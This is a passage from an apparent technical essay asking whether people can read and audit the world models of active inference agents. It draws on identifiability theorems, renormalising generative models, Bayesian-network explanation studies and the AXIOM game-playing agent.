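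These results apply to active inference. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) use "structure learning" as a synonym for causal representation learning, the study of how to recover hidden causes from observations. They say that writing a data-generating process as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their causal links, makes its causal mechanisms transparent. That is true of the network that produced the data, but an agent may learn a different network that fits just as well. They propose scoring candidate networks by how probable each one makes the data. This score can separate two networks that make the same predictions only if the agent's prior assumptions favour one of them, so the proposal depends heavily on the "core knowledge" that they want designers to build in.

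### Conditions under which identification succeeds

Since 2018, researchers have proved that data can determine the hidden variables under various assumptions, with varying amounts of ambiguity. According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), the result is easiest to interpret when each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true variable. The learned variables may still be in a different order, and each may be a reversible function of its true variable, such as the logarithm of a length. A weaker result recovers only groups of variables, and the variables within a group may still be mixed.

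Most of the agents described so far use discrete states, which have an advantage here. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) study hidden yes-or-no variables that influence one another and what an observer sees. They prove that observations alone can determine these variables, except for their order, for all but a negligible set of parameter values. Three such variables have eight joint states. These can be permuted in 40,320 ways, most of which would scramble the variables. The proof first assumes that each observation depends on only some of the variables, and that no variable's set of observations contains another's. This leaves 48 permutations, which only reorder the variables, swap "yes" and "no" within them, or do both. A further assumption, roughly that an observation scores higher when all its causes are present, rules out the swaps and leaves 6.

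The theorem also requires that each variable affect at least three observations, and that there be at least 2K + 1 observations for K variables. An agent would therefore need at least five observations to learn the two variables, rain and sprinklers, in this way, and the umbrella agent has one. Adding a barometer that responds only to rain and a water meter that responds only to sprinklers would help, but the agent would still need two more observations.

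For continuous variables, *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose among the rotations. The method starts with a neural network that has recovered the hidden variables up to an unknown rotation, which earlier work had proved possible for certain Gaussian worlds. It then searches for the rotation with the fewest links between hidden variables and observations. Suppose the cup's position affects only one sensor and the lamp's brightness affects only another. The true variables have two links to the sensors, while u and v have four, so the method selects the true ones.

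The method needs each hidden variable to affect a different set of observations. One set may contain another, which the discrete theorem does not allow. The method also assumes that a variable's effects don't cancel out and hide a link. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that every variable can be recovered up to its order and sign. In experiments, the method did about as well as a benchmark that used the true labels to choose the rotation. When two variables affected exactly the same observations, it recovered them only as a pair. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, so they do not show how often hidden variables affect different sets of observations from a robot's cameras.

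Agents pose a further difficulty because their own choices determine what data they get. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a Gaussian state that changes according to z_next = Az + Ba + noise, where *a* is the action. It proves that a learner can recover the state and the effects of actions up to a rotation. The conditions include that the true state is easier to predict than any nonlinear distortion of it and that the actions vary enough in every state.

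A one-dimensional example shows why the actions have to vary. Let A = 0.5 and B = 1, and suppose the agent always chooses a = 0.2z. The next state is 0.7z on average. A model with A = 0.7 and B = 0 makes the same prediction, but a reader who looked up its B, labelled "effect of the action", would wrongly conclude that the action does nothing. If the actions vary a little, the right model fits the data better, but Zhang, Guan and colleagues show that a model with a small training error can still be very wrong about actions that the agent seldom tries. This is a concern for an agent with high precision and strong preferences, since it repeats the actions it already rates best.

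A diagram can have the correct arrows between variables but misleading names for some of them. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a learner can recover exactly which hidden variables influence which. However, each learned variable may also depend on certain neighbours of the variable it is supposed to represent, so naming it after that variable alone could mislead a reader.

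### Unnamed states in a published maze

The maze task of Wilson and colleagues is a useful check because they support explicit models and chose the task for its clarity. The rat has three actions (left, right and cue) and four observations (cheese, shock, and a card pointing left or right). The hidden states have only numbers for names, so Wilson and colleagues work out what they mean by tracing the links from actions to states and from states to observations. In State 1, which the rat reaches by entering either arm, it has an even chance of cheese or shock. States 2 and 3 each lead to a card pointing in a different direction.

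The researchers could work this out in a paragraph, which counts in favour of explicit models. But the observations and actions already had names, there were only three states, and the researchers had built the model themselves. Their interpretation of State 1 also fits only the moment when the rat first enters an arm. After that, a rat that found cheese there expects more cheese, and one that got a shock expects more shocks. An ordinary model of this type would need two states to record which had happened, but this model uses State 1 for both.

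The paper also gives a number a psychological name. It measures agency by "empowerment", the most information that the agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. At the start, going left and going right both give even odds of cheese and shock, so the rat has only two distinguishable options and its empowerment is 1 bit. In an arm, every action has the same result, so empowerment is 0. After the cue, all three actions have different results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues call these three levels intermediate, low and high agency.

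The labels depend on how the designer codes the observations. The paper notes at the end that the standard maze in pymdp, a software library for active inference, records the rat's position, its reward and the card's direction separately, which makes 24 possible observations. The rat can then tell left from right by its position, so its empowerment is already at the maximum on the first step, although it knows no more about where the cheese is. The paper suggests calculating empowerment only over observations that the agent has preferences about, such as cheese and shock. That is sensible, but someone then has to choose the coding before the measure means anything. The paper also recommends direct controls and changes to preferences for governing agents with intermediate agency, and social or normative influence for those with high agency. If people followed this advice, recoding the observations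 would change how the same rat should be governed.

### How to anchor a name

Designers have several ways to keep a state's name accurate. One is to write table A, which links states to observations, by hand and not let the agent change it. AXIOM, for example, has fixed features for position and colour. With a fixed table, "raining" keeps the same relation to wet pavements for as long as the agent runs, so the drift from 0.9 to 0.98 could not happen. But the relation could still be wrong from the start. The umbrella agent would still give rain a probability of 0.9 whenever a sprinkler wet the pavement. The agent also could not adapt if a sensor wore out or it moved to a drier city.

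Labelling the data is a more direct way to handle the sprinklers. Suppose a person records the true weather on all 40 occasions, and the agent adds each observation to the state that the person names. The count for "raining" goes from 9 wet and 1 dry to 19 and 1, or 0.95 wet. If "not raining" began with 1 wet and 9 dry, it now has 31 and 9, or 0.78 wet. With even prior odds, a wet pavement raises the probability of rain only to 0.55. The name is now accurate, and anyone who reads the table can see that the pavement is a poor guide to the weather. Labels can also be used to determine which number goes with which state, or which rotation is correct. However, someone has to know the truth and record it, and the labels are evidence for the name only in conditions like those in which people collected them. If the agent keeps learning after the labelling stops, what the state represents can drift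 away from its name again.

An owner could test this state in the same way as the robot's "door locked" state, by turning on a sprinkler on a dry day and checking whether the agent's belief in "raining" goes up. Both auditors and learners can use interventions like this to separate causes that normally occur together. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) models how cells respond to experimental changes and shows that, under its assumptions, a learner can recover each hidden variable that responds to the changes, up to order and scale. The learner can recover the variables that do not respond only as a group, in which they may be mixed together. An experimenter who wants a reliable name for every variable therefore has to find something that disturbs each of them, which may be expensive, dangerous or, as with rain, impossible.

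Interventions also do not determine the scale of a continuous variable. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews results for a simple case in which observations are linear mixtures of the hidden variables. Even given the causal diagram and a list of the variables the experimenter changed, a learning algorithm can recover the hidden variables only up to order and scale. An agent might therefore have a variable that tracks temperature, but nobody could convert a value of 3 to degrees without first comparing the variable with a thermometer.

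If a person wrote the model and the agent cannot change it, the accuracy of a state's name depends mostly on whether that person described the world correctly. If the agent learns its own states or keeps adjusting its tables, somebody has to test each name separately. The owner also has to repeat the tests from time to time, because what the agent learns from another month of sprinklers could make a name wrong after it had passed.

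## Whether people can still read the model when it is large

Even if every state in a model has an accurate name, there may be too many states for a person to take in. The rat's model has eight joint states. A warehouse robot has to track its position, battery, load, several doors and much else, and each variable a designer adds multiplies the number of joint states.

### Counting states and table entries

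Suppose the robot's model has ten hidden variables, or factors, with ten values each. Together they have 10 billion (10¹⁰) joint states. A single transition table would need a row and a column for each joint state, or 10²⁰ entries per action. If each factor changes independently of the others, the designer can instead give each one its own table, with 10 × 10 = 100 entries per action. The ten tables have 1,000 entries per action in total. At one entry per second, a person could read these in about 17 minutes, whereas reading a list of the joint states would take over 300 years.

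The saving shrinks when factors affect each other. If the battery drains faster under a heavy load, its table needs a column for every combination of charge and load, and grows from 100 entries to 1,000. The likelihood table can grow much more. An observation with ten possible values needs 100 entries if it depends on one factor, 1,000 if it depends on two, and 100 billion if it depends on all ten.

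### How observations tie causes together

An agent's beliefs can be hard to follow even when its tables are small, because an observation can make independent causes dependent. Suppose the umbrella agent now has separate variables for rain and the sprinkler, each with a probability of 0.5, and the pavement is wet exactly when it rains or the sprinkler is on, or both. A wet pavement leaves three equally likely possibilities: rain alone, the sprinkler alone, or both. The agent therefore gives each cause a probability of 2/3. A reader who saw only these two numbers and assumed the causes were still independent would calculate a probability of 1/9 that neither occurred, which the wet pavement rules out. If the agent then learns that the sprinkler was on, its belief in rain falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although neither directly affects the other in the model.

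Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, call two causes with a shared effect a converging connection. The causes stay independent only until someone observes the effect or one of its consequences. In the robot's model, a belief about ten independent factors with ten states each needs 100 probabilities. After one observation that depends on all ten factors, the exact belief may need a probability for each of the 10 billion joint states. Many agents keep a separate list for each factor and ignore the dependencies between them, which makes their beliefs shorter but less accurate.

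These links also limit how far anyone can break an explanation into simple pieces. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, give the example of an effect that happens exactly when two causes, each with even odds, are both present. The odds of the effect start at 1 to 3, and learning that one cause is present triples them to 1 to 1. A reader who treated the two causes as separate arguments would triple the odds twice and get 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75, when the effect is certain. Their software therefore searches for facts that it has to present together. The number of combinations to check grows so quickly that they recommend the method for networks of about 20 variables with few loops.

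### Renormalising generative models

The main attempt to scale up discrete active inference models is the renormalising generative model, which Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) introduced in *From pixels to planning*. The name comes from physics, where renormalisation means describing a system at coarser and coarser scales while keeping the properties of interest. For a video, the software builds the model in four steps:

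1. It cuts each image into small blocks, finds the patterns that vary most within each block, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a few levels.
2. It groups neighbouring blocks and lists every distinct combination of values that each group takes in the training data. Each combination becomes one state of a new, higher-level variable.
3. It records which states follow which, and joins successive time steps in pairs. A state at the next level up then stands for a starting point and the path from it, so that the model treats a short sequence as a single event.
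4. It repeats the second and third steps until one variable covers the whole image.

Suppose a model groups a strip of four lamps into a left pair and a right pair. The lamps can make 16 patterns, but the training data contain only three: all off, the left pair on, and the right pair on. Each pair then has two states, "both off" and "both on", and the top variable has three states, one for each pattern. The model has no state for all four lamps on, although each half of that pattern appears in the training data.

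Each variable has only one parent at the level above, so two causes never share an effect. This avoids the wet pavement problem and makes inference fast. But it also means that the top level has no separate factors, only a single variable with a state for each whole situation.

Friston and colleagues applied the method to images, video, sound and simple games:

| Task | Data used to build the structure | Levels | States at the top |
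|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 13 images of each digit | 4 | 10 |
| Dove flapping its wings | 64 frames | 2 | 8 |
| Ball on a chaotic path | 512 frames | 3 | 64 |
| Robin feeding and preening | 128 frames | 3 | 16 |
| Birdsong | about 8 seconds | 4 | 8 |
| Jazz piano | 36 seconds | 3 | 16 |
| Pong | 1,024 frames | 3 | 233 |

The lower levels can be much larger. The digit model has over 6,000 states at the first level and about 1,000 at the second. Friston and colleagues give two sizes for the third level, about 500 and 130, and the smaller figure matches the 130 training images. After further training on 10,000 images, the model correctly classified 95.1% of unseen digits, and 99.8% of the half that were most probable under the model. The Pong model took about 18 seconds to build on a personal computer, and its agent never missed the ball in the demonstration. In a simplified version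 of Breakout, the agent missed occasionally. The researchers chose not to benchmark these models against other methods.

### What a compressed state means to a reader

A table with 233 top-level states is small enough to print, but nobody named the states. Their number suggests that most of them stand for a single moment in the training data. The robin video contains 16 stretches of eight frames and the ball video contains 64, and their models have 16 and 64 top-level states. The software found no two stretches alike in either video, so each state records one moment of it. The Pong data contain 256 stretches of four frames, which gave 233 states, so at least 210 of these states stand for something that happened only once and mean roughly "the game looks as it did at this point in the recording".

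A reader can at least see what a state predicts, because the model can generate the corresponding images. Friston and colleagues did this for the digits and found that changing a state at the upper levels altered the whole image, while changing one at the lower levels altered a small patch. At five seconds each, all 233 Pong clips would take about 20 minutes to watch.

The clips would not show which features matter. A person writing a model of Pong would probably include variables for the ball's position, its direction and the paddle's position, and a reader could look up the agent's belief about each. The renormalising model has no such variables at its top level. The ball appears separately only at the bottom level, as one of five values that each of 108 screen locations can take. To find out when the agent expects the ball to go left, a reader would have to go through the clips and collect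 the states in which it does.

Compressed states can also match units that people already use. Each top-level state in the jazz model lasts one bar, a unit a musician could name, but this is partly because the researchers set the smallest time step to about a quarter of a bar. The top-level states in the digit model are named 0 to 9 because people supplied those labels.

The method also keeps models small by leaving things out. Friston and colleagues call such models "necessarily brittle" because they do not recognise new events. A model that covered more situations would need more states, and a reader would have more clips to watch. In *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that discrete models scale poorly to high dimensions and that current methods for learning their structure are limited in scale. They propose combining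 discrete models with continuous ones, and point to AXIOM, which has far fewer parameters than a competing neural network agent. They also say that structured models have already achieved interpretability through sparse connections and hierarchy, but they cite no test in which people tried to read such a model.

### What happens when people try

No published study seems to have tested whether people can understand an active inference agent from its model. The closest evidence comes from work on Bayesian networks, which also consist of named variables, arrows and probability tables but usually lack actions and preferences.

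Researchers have tried versions of one explanation method on three audiences. The method explains a prediction at three levels, listing first the evidence for and against it, then the intermediate variables that carry the evidence, and then the effect of the evidence on those variables. Kyrimi and colleagues tested it on 16 clinicians, who judged ten cases of possible coagulopathy, a disorder in which blood fails to clot properly. Each clinician saw the network's prediction for every case and an explanation for half of them. They rated 65.2% of the explanations as clear, but the explanations did not significantly increase their trust in the predictions and did not change what they planned to do next. One clinician asked why blood in the chest was "very important" at the first level of the explanation and only "partially supporting" at the third. The study could not show whether explanations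 help people catch errors, because it used only cases that the network had predicted correctly.

An earlier version did worse with a more general audience. In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) showed 20 people a network about a homicide and four kinds of explanation, including this earlier version. Thirteen people could not draw any conclusion from it. Eleven said the network gave them the most insight, more than chose any of the explanations. This is encouraging for people who want to show users the model directly, but the researchers measured only whether people thought they understood, not whether they were right.

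The third audience was 25 people working in computer science and engineering, most of whom knew little about Bayesian networks. Sevilla and colleagues compared the older method with their own, which traces the path from the evidence to the conclusion, and with a plain display of the network before and after the evidence. Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand on a five-point scale, giving the path method 4.1, the plain display 3.24 and the older method 3.15. These participants were also rating their own understanding. The researchers had excluded four people who misunderstood the task or rushed through it, so the scores may be a little high. Even with a small teaching network about lung disease, the median participant needed 25 minutes for two scenarios.

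Much larger experiments have measured what people can do with a visible model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with the help of a formula. The simpler version used two features:

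price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and saw either its formula or only its output. The fifth group had no model. Participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the flat's price themselves. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for all the ordinary flats, so any differences between the four groups on those flats came from how the researchers presented the model.

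People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its output, which supports the premise for very small models. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. Seeing the two-feature formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers then tested whether people could spot a mistake. They invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw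 the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, with 800 people, the effect came back but essentially disappeared among those who also saw a warning that the flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the odd combination of rooms.

An advocate could fairly object that the participants were members of the public, not readers fluent in the model, and that a price formula is not an agent. The researchers' own experience also supports the advocates. They designed the misleading flats by looking at how much the formula added for each bathroom, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The same formula therefore helped experts looking for faults in advance and hindered users judging one flat at a time. But that formula had only three numbers, and people already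 struggled with the version that had eight features.

More recent work suggests that explanations can help in some settings. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports that explanations mattered but their format did not, in a randomised comparison of pictures, rules and text. The explanations were of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Other researchers have designed tests that would suit active inference agents well. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes an experiment in which people are given a causal graph explaining a game-playing agent, then predict what the agent will do a few steps later. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and asked them to find the cause of an agent's failures.

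### Reading only the part that matters

An auditor who wants to check one decision may not need to read the whole model. In a Bayesian network, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents form its Markov blanket. If the auditor knows the value of every variable in the blanket, nothing else in the network can change the prediction for that variable. If each variable has at most three parents and three children, the blanket contains at most 3 + 3 + (3 × 2) = 12 variables, however large the network is.

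Sometimes a reader needs to inspect only part of a variable's Markov blanket. In the coagulopathy network, the target variable's blanket contains 11 variables. Kyrimi and colleagues' software left out two that the doctors had already observed and others that carried no evidence in that case. A doctor can reasonably be expected to think about the two intermediate variables that remained, the severity of the injury and the supply of oxygen to the tissues.

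Reading only a variable's Markov blanket works when each variable depends directly on only a few others. If one observation depends on all ten factors of the robot's model, every factor is in the blanket of every other, and the auditor has to read the whole model. The auditor can also ignore the rest of the network only if the values inside the blanket are known. When some of them are hidden, evidence from outside the blanket can still affect the variable, and the auditor has to trace it.

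Software that picks out the important evidence can also miss some. Kyrimi and colleagues' method removes one piece of evidence at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. Suppose a robot may enter a room only if the door is open and the light is green, and it observes that the door is closed and the light is red. Removing either fact alone leaves the prediction the same, so the method would count neither as important, although together they fully explain why the robot stayed outside.

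With an active inference agent, the auditor also has to follow the planning. If the agent has no habits and its precision is 1, the ratio between the probabilities of two plans is

P(π₁) / P(π₂) = exp( G(π₂) − G(π₁) )

If a plan's expected free energy, G, is a sum with one term for each factor, an auditor comparing two plans can ignore any factor they affect equally, because its terms cancel. A robot's choice between two corridors might then depend on only two of its ten factors. The battery could make the choice harder to explain, because every trip drains it and a low charge limits every later trip. To explain why the robot took the shorter corridor, the auditor might have to look at all the deliveries the robot was planning for the rest of the day.

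The renormalising Pong model is well suited to questions about single decisions. Each variable has one parent and there are only three levels, so an auditor could trace a paddle movement up to the current event, then see which of the possible next events lead to a hit. But the model has no state for the situation after a miss, because the researchers built it from 1,024 frames, selected from 21,280 frames of random play by keeping sequences that led from one hit to the next without a miss. An auditor could not find out what the agent would do after a miss by tracing successful shots.

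Software can answer some questions about the whole model that would take a person too long to answer. Friston and colleagues worked backwards from every event that contains a hit and found that the agent could reach a hit within 16 events from nearly every state. They could do this because they had specified which events contain a hit. To find out whether the agent tends to leave one corner undefended, an auditor would first have to work out which of the 233 unnamed states show an undefended corner.

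## What can be read when the agent builds its own model

The Pong agent's software built its 233 states from a fixed set of recorded frames. Other agents add and remove parts of their models while they act, so anyone inspecting one has to work out why a part exists as well as what it stands for. The part may exist because the world contains something of that kind, or only because a designer's setting made the model add parts readily.

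### How an agent scores a structure

There are more than a trillion ways to connect ten variables with arrows that never form a loop, according to Da Costa and colleagues in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, even if the variables have no names to tell them apart. No agent can try them all, so it compares a few candidates. The usual score is the evidence, meaning the probability that a structure gives to the data, averaged over all the values its parameters could have. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues split its logarithm into two parts:

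log evidence = accuracy − complexity

The agent chooses between models using the same measures of fit and of change in belief that the maze rat used to infer where the cheese was.

Suppose the rat does not know whether the card has anything to do with the cheese. One candidate structure has no link between them, so the card is right half the time by luck. The other has a link of unknown reliability *r*, and the rat starts out treating every value of *r* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The rat then watches ten trials. The table gives the scores, in nats, for two possible results:

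| Result | Structure | Accuracy | Complexity | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card right 7 times | No link | −6.93 | 0 | −6.93 |
| Card right 7 times | Link | −6.55 | 0.64 | −7.19 |
| Card right 9 times | No link | −6.93 | 0 | −6.93 |
| Card right 9 times | Link | −3.74 | 0.96 | −4.70 |

If the card is right seven times, the model with the link fits the data slightly better, but not by enough to justify the added complexity. The data are 1.29 times as probable without the link. If the card is right nine times, the data are 9.3 times as probable with the link.

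The result for seven also depends on what the designer assumed. If the designer assumes that a linked card can be useless but never worse than useless, so that *r* starts out between 0.5 and 1, the same ten trials favour the link by a factor of 1.38. A reader who sees an arrow between the cheese and the card in the finished diagram cannot tell from the diagram alone whether it came from the trials or from the designer's assumption.

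### Removing parts that the data do not support

An agent that starts with the link can score the simpler structure without going through the trials again. The method is called Bayesian model reduction, and it needs only the beliefs that the agent already has:

P(data | simpler model) / P(data | full model) = average of [simpler prior / full prior], taken over the agent's posterior belief

In the card example, the simpler prior puts all its weight on *r* = 0.5. The formula then reduces to the density of the rat's posterior belief at 0.5 divided by its original density there. After seven correct cards, this ratio is 1.29, the same as in the direct calculation, so the rat deletes the link. After nine, it is 0.11, so the rat keeps the link.

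Da Costa and colleagues advise using the method only after the agent has collected enough data, and ten trials are too few here. If the card went on to be right in 70 out of 100 trials, the evidence would favour the link by more than 400 to 1, and a rat that had deleted the link would need a way to restore it.

Once the rat has deleted the link, its model doesn't record how close the decision was. In this case it was close, since a ratio of 1.29 is little better than a toss-up. An agent could preserve this information by keeping several structures and a probability for each. In *Natural Building Blocks*, Da Costa and colleagues say that current systems measure uncertainty about states and parameters but not about structure. So a reader may currently see precise probabilities inside a structure that the agent only slightly preferred.

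### AXIOM's four mixture models

The most developed agent of this kind is AXIOM, which learns simple arcade games from the image on the screen. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AXIOM*. It uses no neural networks. Its model of the world consists of four mixture models, each of which sorts its input into clusters with their own typical values:

| Mixture model | What it sorts | What one cluster stands for | Most clusters allowed |
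|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | the position and colour of each pixel | one object on the screen | 32 |
| Types | the colour and shape of each object | a type of object | 32 |
| Motions | how an object changes between frames | a way of moving, such as falling | 500 |
| Interactions | an object's position, velocity, type and nearest neighbour, with the action and reward | a situation, with the motion and reward that go with it | 5,000 |

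In the game Explode, a bomber moves along the top of the screen dropping bombs, and the player slides a bucket along the bottom to catch them. AXIOM first groups the pixels into a bucket, a bomber and a bomb, and assigns each one a type. It then finds the interaction cluster that best matches each object's situation. For a bomb just above the bucket, this might be a cluster that predicts a reward. The cluster also determines the object's motion, a linear formula for its next position based on its current state. AXIOM repeats these predictions for up to 32 steps ahead, compares many sequences of actions, and takes the first action of the best one.

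All objects share one list of motions and one list of interactions, so the agent can apply what it learns from one bomb to every later bomb that it assigns the same type.

### How AXIOM adds and merges clusters

For each new input, the software calculates a log probability under every existing cluster. If the highest log probability reaches a threshold, the input joins the corresponding cluster. Otherwise the software creates a new cluster from the input, unless the model already has the maximum number of clusters.

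The threshold partly determines how many types the agent finds. Suppose the objects of a "red" type have an average redness of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is −10. A new object with a redness of 0.6 scores −3.1 and joins the type, while one with a redness of 0.3 scores −16.6 and starts a new type. With a threshold of −2, neither would have joined. Heins and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of cluster, so the number of types in a trained agent partly reflects the researchers' choices.

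To keep the interaction model from filling up with clusters that each describe one event, the software tries merging up to 2,000 pairs of similar interaction clusters every 500 frames. It tests each merge on data it generates from the model, and keeps the merge if the model's predictions of reward and motion are at least as good as before. For example, the agent may lose a point each time a ball gets past it at a different place along the bottom of the screen. By merging the clusters for these events, it can learn that it loses a point wherever the ball gets past it along the bottom, including at places where it has never missed.

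Merging gives a reader fewer clusters to look at, and in Explode their number fell sharply during training. But merged clusters are easy to misread. If the agent missed the ball at horizontal positions 20 and 80 and those clusters were merged, the new cluster is centred near 50, where no miss happened. A reader has to look at the cluster's spread as well as its centre. Labels also need regular checking, because a game of 10,000 steps allows about 20 rounds of merging, and any round could absorb a cluster that somebody had already labelled.

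The test for merging also ignores differences that matter to people but do not affect reward or motion. A warehouse robot using this test might stop in the same way whether it bumps into a box or a person's foot. If the reward is also the same, the test provides no basis for separating the two events, and an auditor looking for collisions with people might find only a cluster for collisions in general.

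The motion clusters are more stable. Once AXIOM has added a motion, its formula never changes, so a correct label such as "falling straight down" stays correct. The agent can still start using that motion in new situations.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two agents that use neural networks. BBF learns which actions pay off without building a model of the world, while DreamerV3 learns a world model made of neural networks. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games, gaining a point for a success and losing one for a failure. These are the average total scores over ten runs for seven of the games:

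| Game | The player's task | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | collect items and avoid obstacles | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | collect coins and avoid dogs | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Impact | break bricks with a ball | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Explode | catch falling bombs | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Drive | avoid other cars | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Jump | jump over obstacles | −55 | −96 | −55 |
| Cross | cross a busy road | −68 | −48 | −27 |

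The paper's text describes AXIOM as matching or beating both rivals in every game, but its table shows AXIOM last in Drive and Cross. AXIOM had the highest average in six games and tied with the better rival in two. Its results in Cross varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 36), but in Drive it trailed BBF by 12 points, more than the spread of either agent's scores.

The large wins show that an agent with a structured model can learn quickly from pixels, at least in games that suit it. The researchers designed the games themselves, with single-coloured shapes that move smoothly and interact occasionally, and AXIOM's model assumes a world much like this. The short time limit also helped AXIOM. When the rivals had 100,000 steps, BBF did as well at Hunt as AXIOM had after 10,000, though neither rival caught up at Gold.

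AXIOM is also much smaller, with between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It is still far too big for a person to read through. At one number per second, the smallest version would take about three and a half days without a break, and the largest would take over 18 days.

### What designers fixed and what the agent learned

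Heins and colleagues say that people can interpret AXIOM's variables directly, in terms such as shape, colour and position. This is true of its description of an object, which consists of ten numbers: two each for position, velocity and size, three for colour, and one for how long the object has been out of sight. The agent did not discover these features. Its designers chose them and fixed how position and colour relate to the pixels, so these names cannot drift as the umbrella agent's "raining" did. The rest of the model is also a mixture of design and learning:

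| Part | What designers fixed | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | the ten features | how many objects there are, and their features |
| Types | that a type depends on colour and shape | how many types there are, and what each looks like |
| Motions | that every motion is linear | which motions occur |
| Interactions | that only the nearest object within a certain distance counts | which situations lead to which motions and rewards |

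A reader can learn a good deal from the fixed parts before the agent has played. For example, if the player in Gold is between a coin and a dog, the interaction model uses only the closer one. An engineer could predict from this that AXIOM might do badly in games where two objects affect a third at the same time. BBF's architecture has no equally simple feature from which to predict where it might do badly.

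The learned parts have no names, but some are easy to identify. A person can recognise the bomb from the average colour and shape of its type. The interaction clusters are harder to identify, because each one combines seven continuous quantities with several lists of probabilities, and there can be thousands of them.

The researchers' main evidence is a plot of the interaction clusters for Impact, a version of Breakout. It shows where on the screen the agent expects to gain or lose points, with a cluster of expected losses at the bottom, where the player misses the ball. The plot is easy to understand, but anyone who has played Breakout would already expect the losses to be there. It therefore shows that the agent learned something sensible, but is weak evidence that people could learn something new.

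The game Cross provides better evidence. The player gains a point for reaching the far side of the road, and loses a point and returns to the start after being hit by a car. When the researchers removed the information term from AXIOM's planning, the score rose from −68 to −7, the best result of any agent they tested on this game. The clusters show that the score rose because the agent, after running into cars in the nearest lanes, had learned to expect a loss from moving forward and had stopped trying to cross. Someone watching the game would also have noticed the player standing still, but would have had to guess the reason.

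The researchers also used the clusters to explain why the full agent did so badly. Merging had combined uneventful moves up the road into one cluster, which the agent soon learned well. Collisions with different cars were still new, so the information term drew the agent towards them. Without merging, each position on the road kept its own cluster, the agent was drawn to the far side because it had rarely been there, and the score improved to −34. The diagnosis is useful, but the researchers had built the agent and were explaining results they already had.

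### Changing the colours

Halfway through training, Heins and colleagues changed the shapes or colours of everything in the games. AXIOM handled new shapes well because it still assigned the objects to the right types. New colours often lowered its score for a while. In Explode, the agent created new types for the recoloured player and bomb, and assigned the bomber, now yellow, to the type it had used for the player.

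If someone had labelled that type "player" before the change, the label would now be wrong. The agent would be applying what it had learned about the bucket to the bomber, and a log of its beliefs would show, with high confidence, a player at the top of the screen. Anyone comparing the log with the image would see the mistake at once. In a warehouse with hundreds of objects and nobody watching the cameras, a similar mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

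The researchers then fixed the problem by making the software ignore colour and identify types by shape alone. In Explode, the agent then recognised all three objects, and its score no longer dropped. This is the paper's strongest evidence for readable models, because the researchers could find the three numbers responsible and leave them out of one calculation without retraining the agent. Nobody knows how to make such a precise change to BBF by looking at its weights.

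The repair made no difference in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape, or in Fruits, where fruits and rocks do. The researchers knew that the colours had changed and when, so they did not have to diagnose the fault from the model. Neither change affected BBF's performance, so it didn't seem to need a repair. Heins and colleagues suspect that this was because BBF had not yet learned much that a change could disrupt.

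The repair worked because the designers had represented colour separately in the model. If the agent had learned its own features, it might have mixed colour with size and speed, leaving no separate numbers for colour that could be left out. The experiment therefore supports fixing an agent's features in advance more than reading the structure an agent has learned.

Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports a test in which outsiders tried to predict or correct AXIOM's behaviour. Such a test could give them the clusters from an agent trained on an unfamiliar game and ask what will happen when the colours change. The bomber would be a good test case because its mistaken type follows from the agent's stored colours and shapes, so a careful reader could in principle predict it.

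### When several structures fit the same data

Even with unlimited data, an agent may be unable to tell which of several structures is correct. Suppose a machine has three lamps, X, Y and Z. Each is on half the time. X and Y match on 90% of occasions, Y and Z match on 80%, and X tells an observer nothing about Z once the observer knows Y. At least three wirings would produce this pattern:

- X controls Y, and Y controls Z.
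- Z controls Y, and Y controls X.
- Y controls both X and Z.

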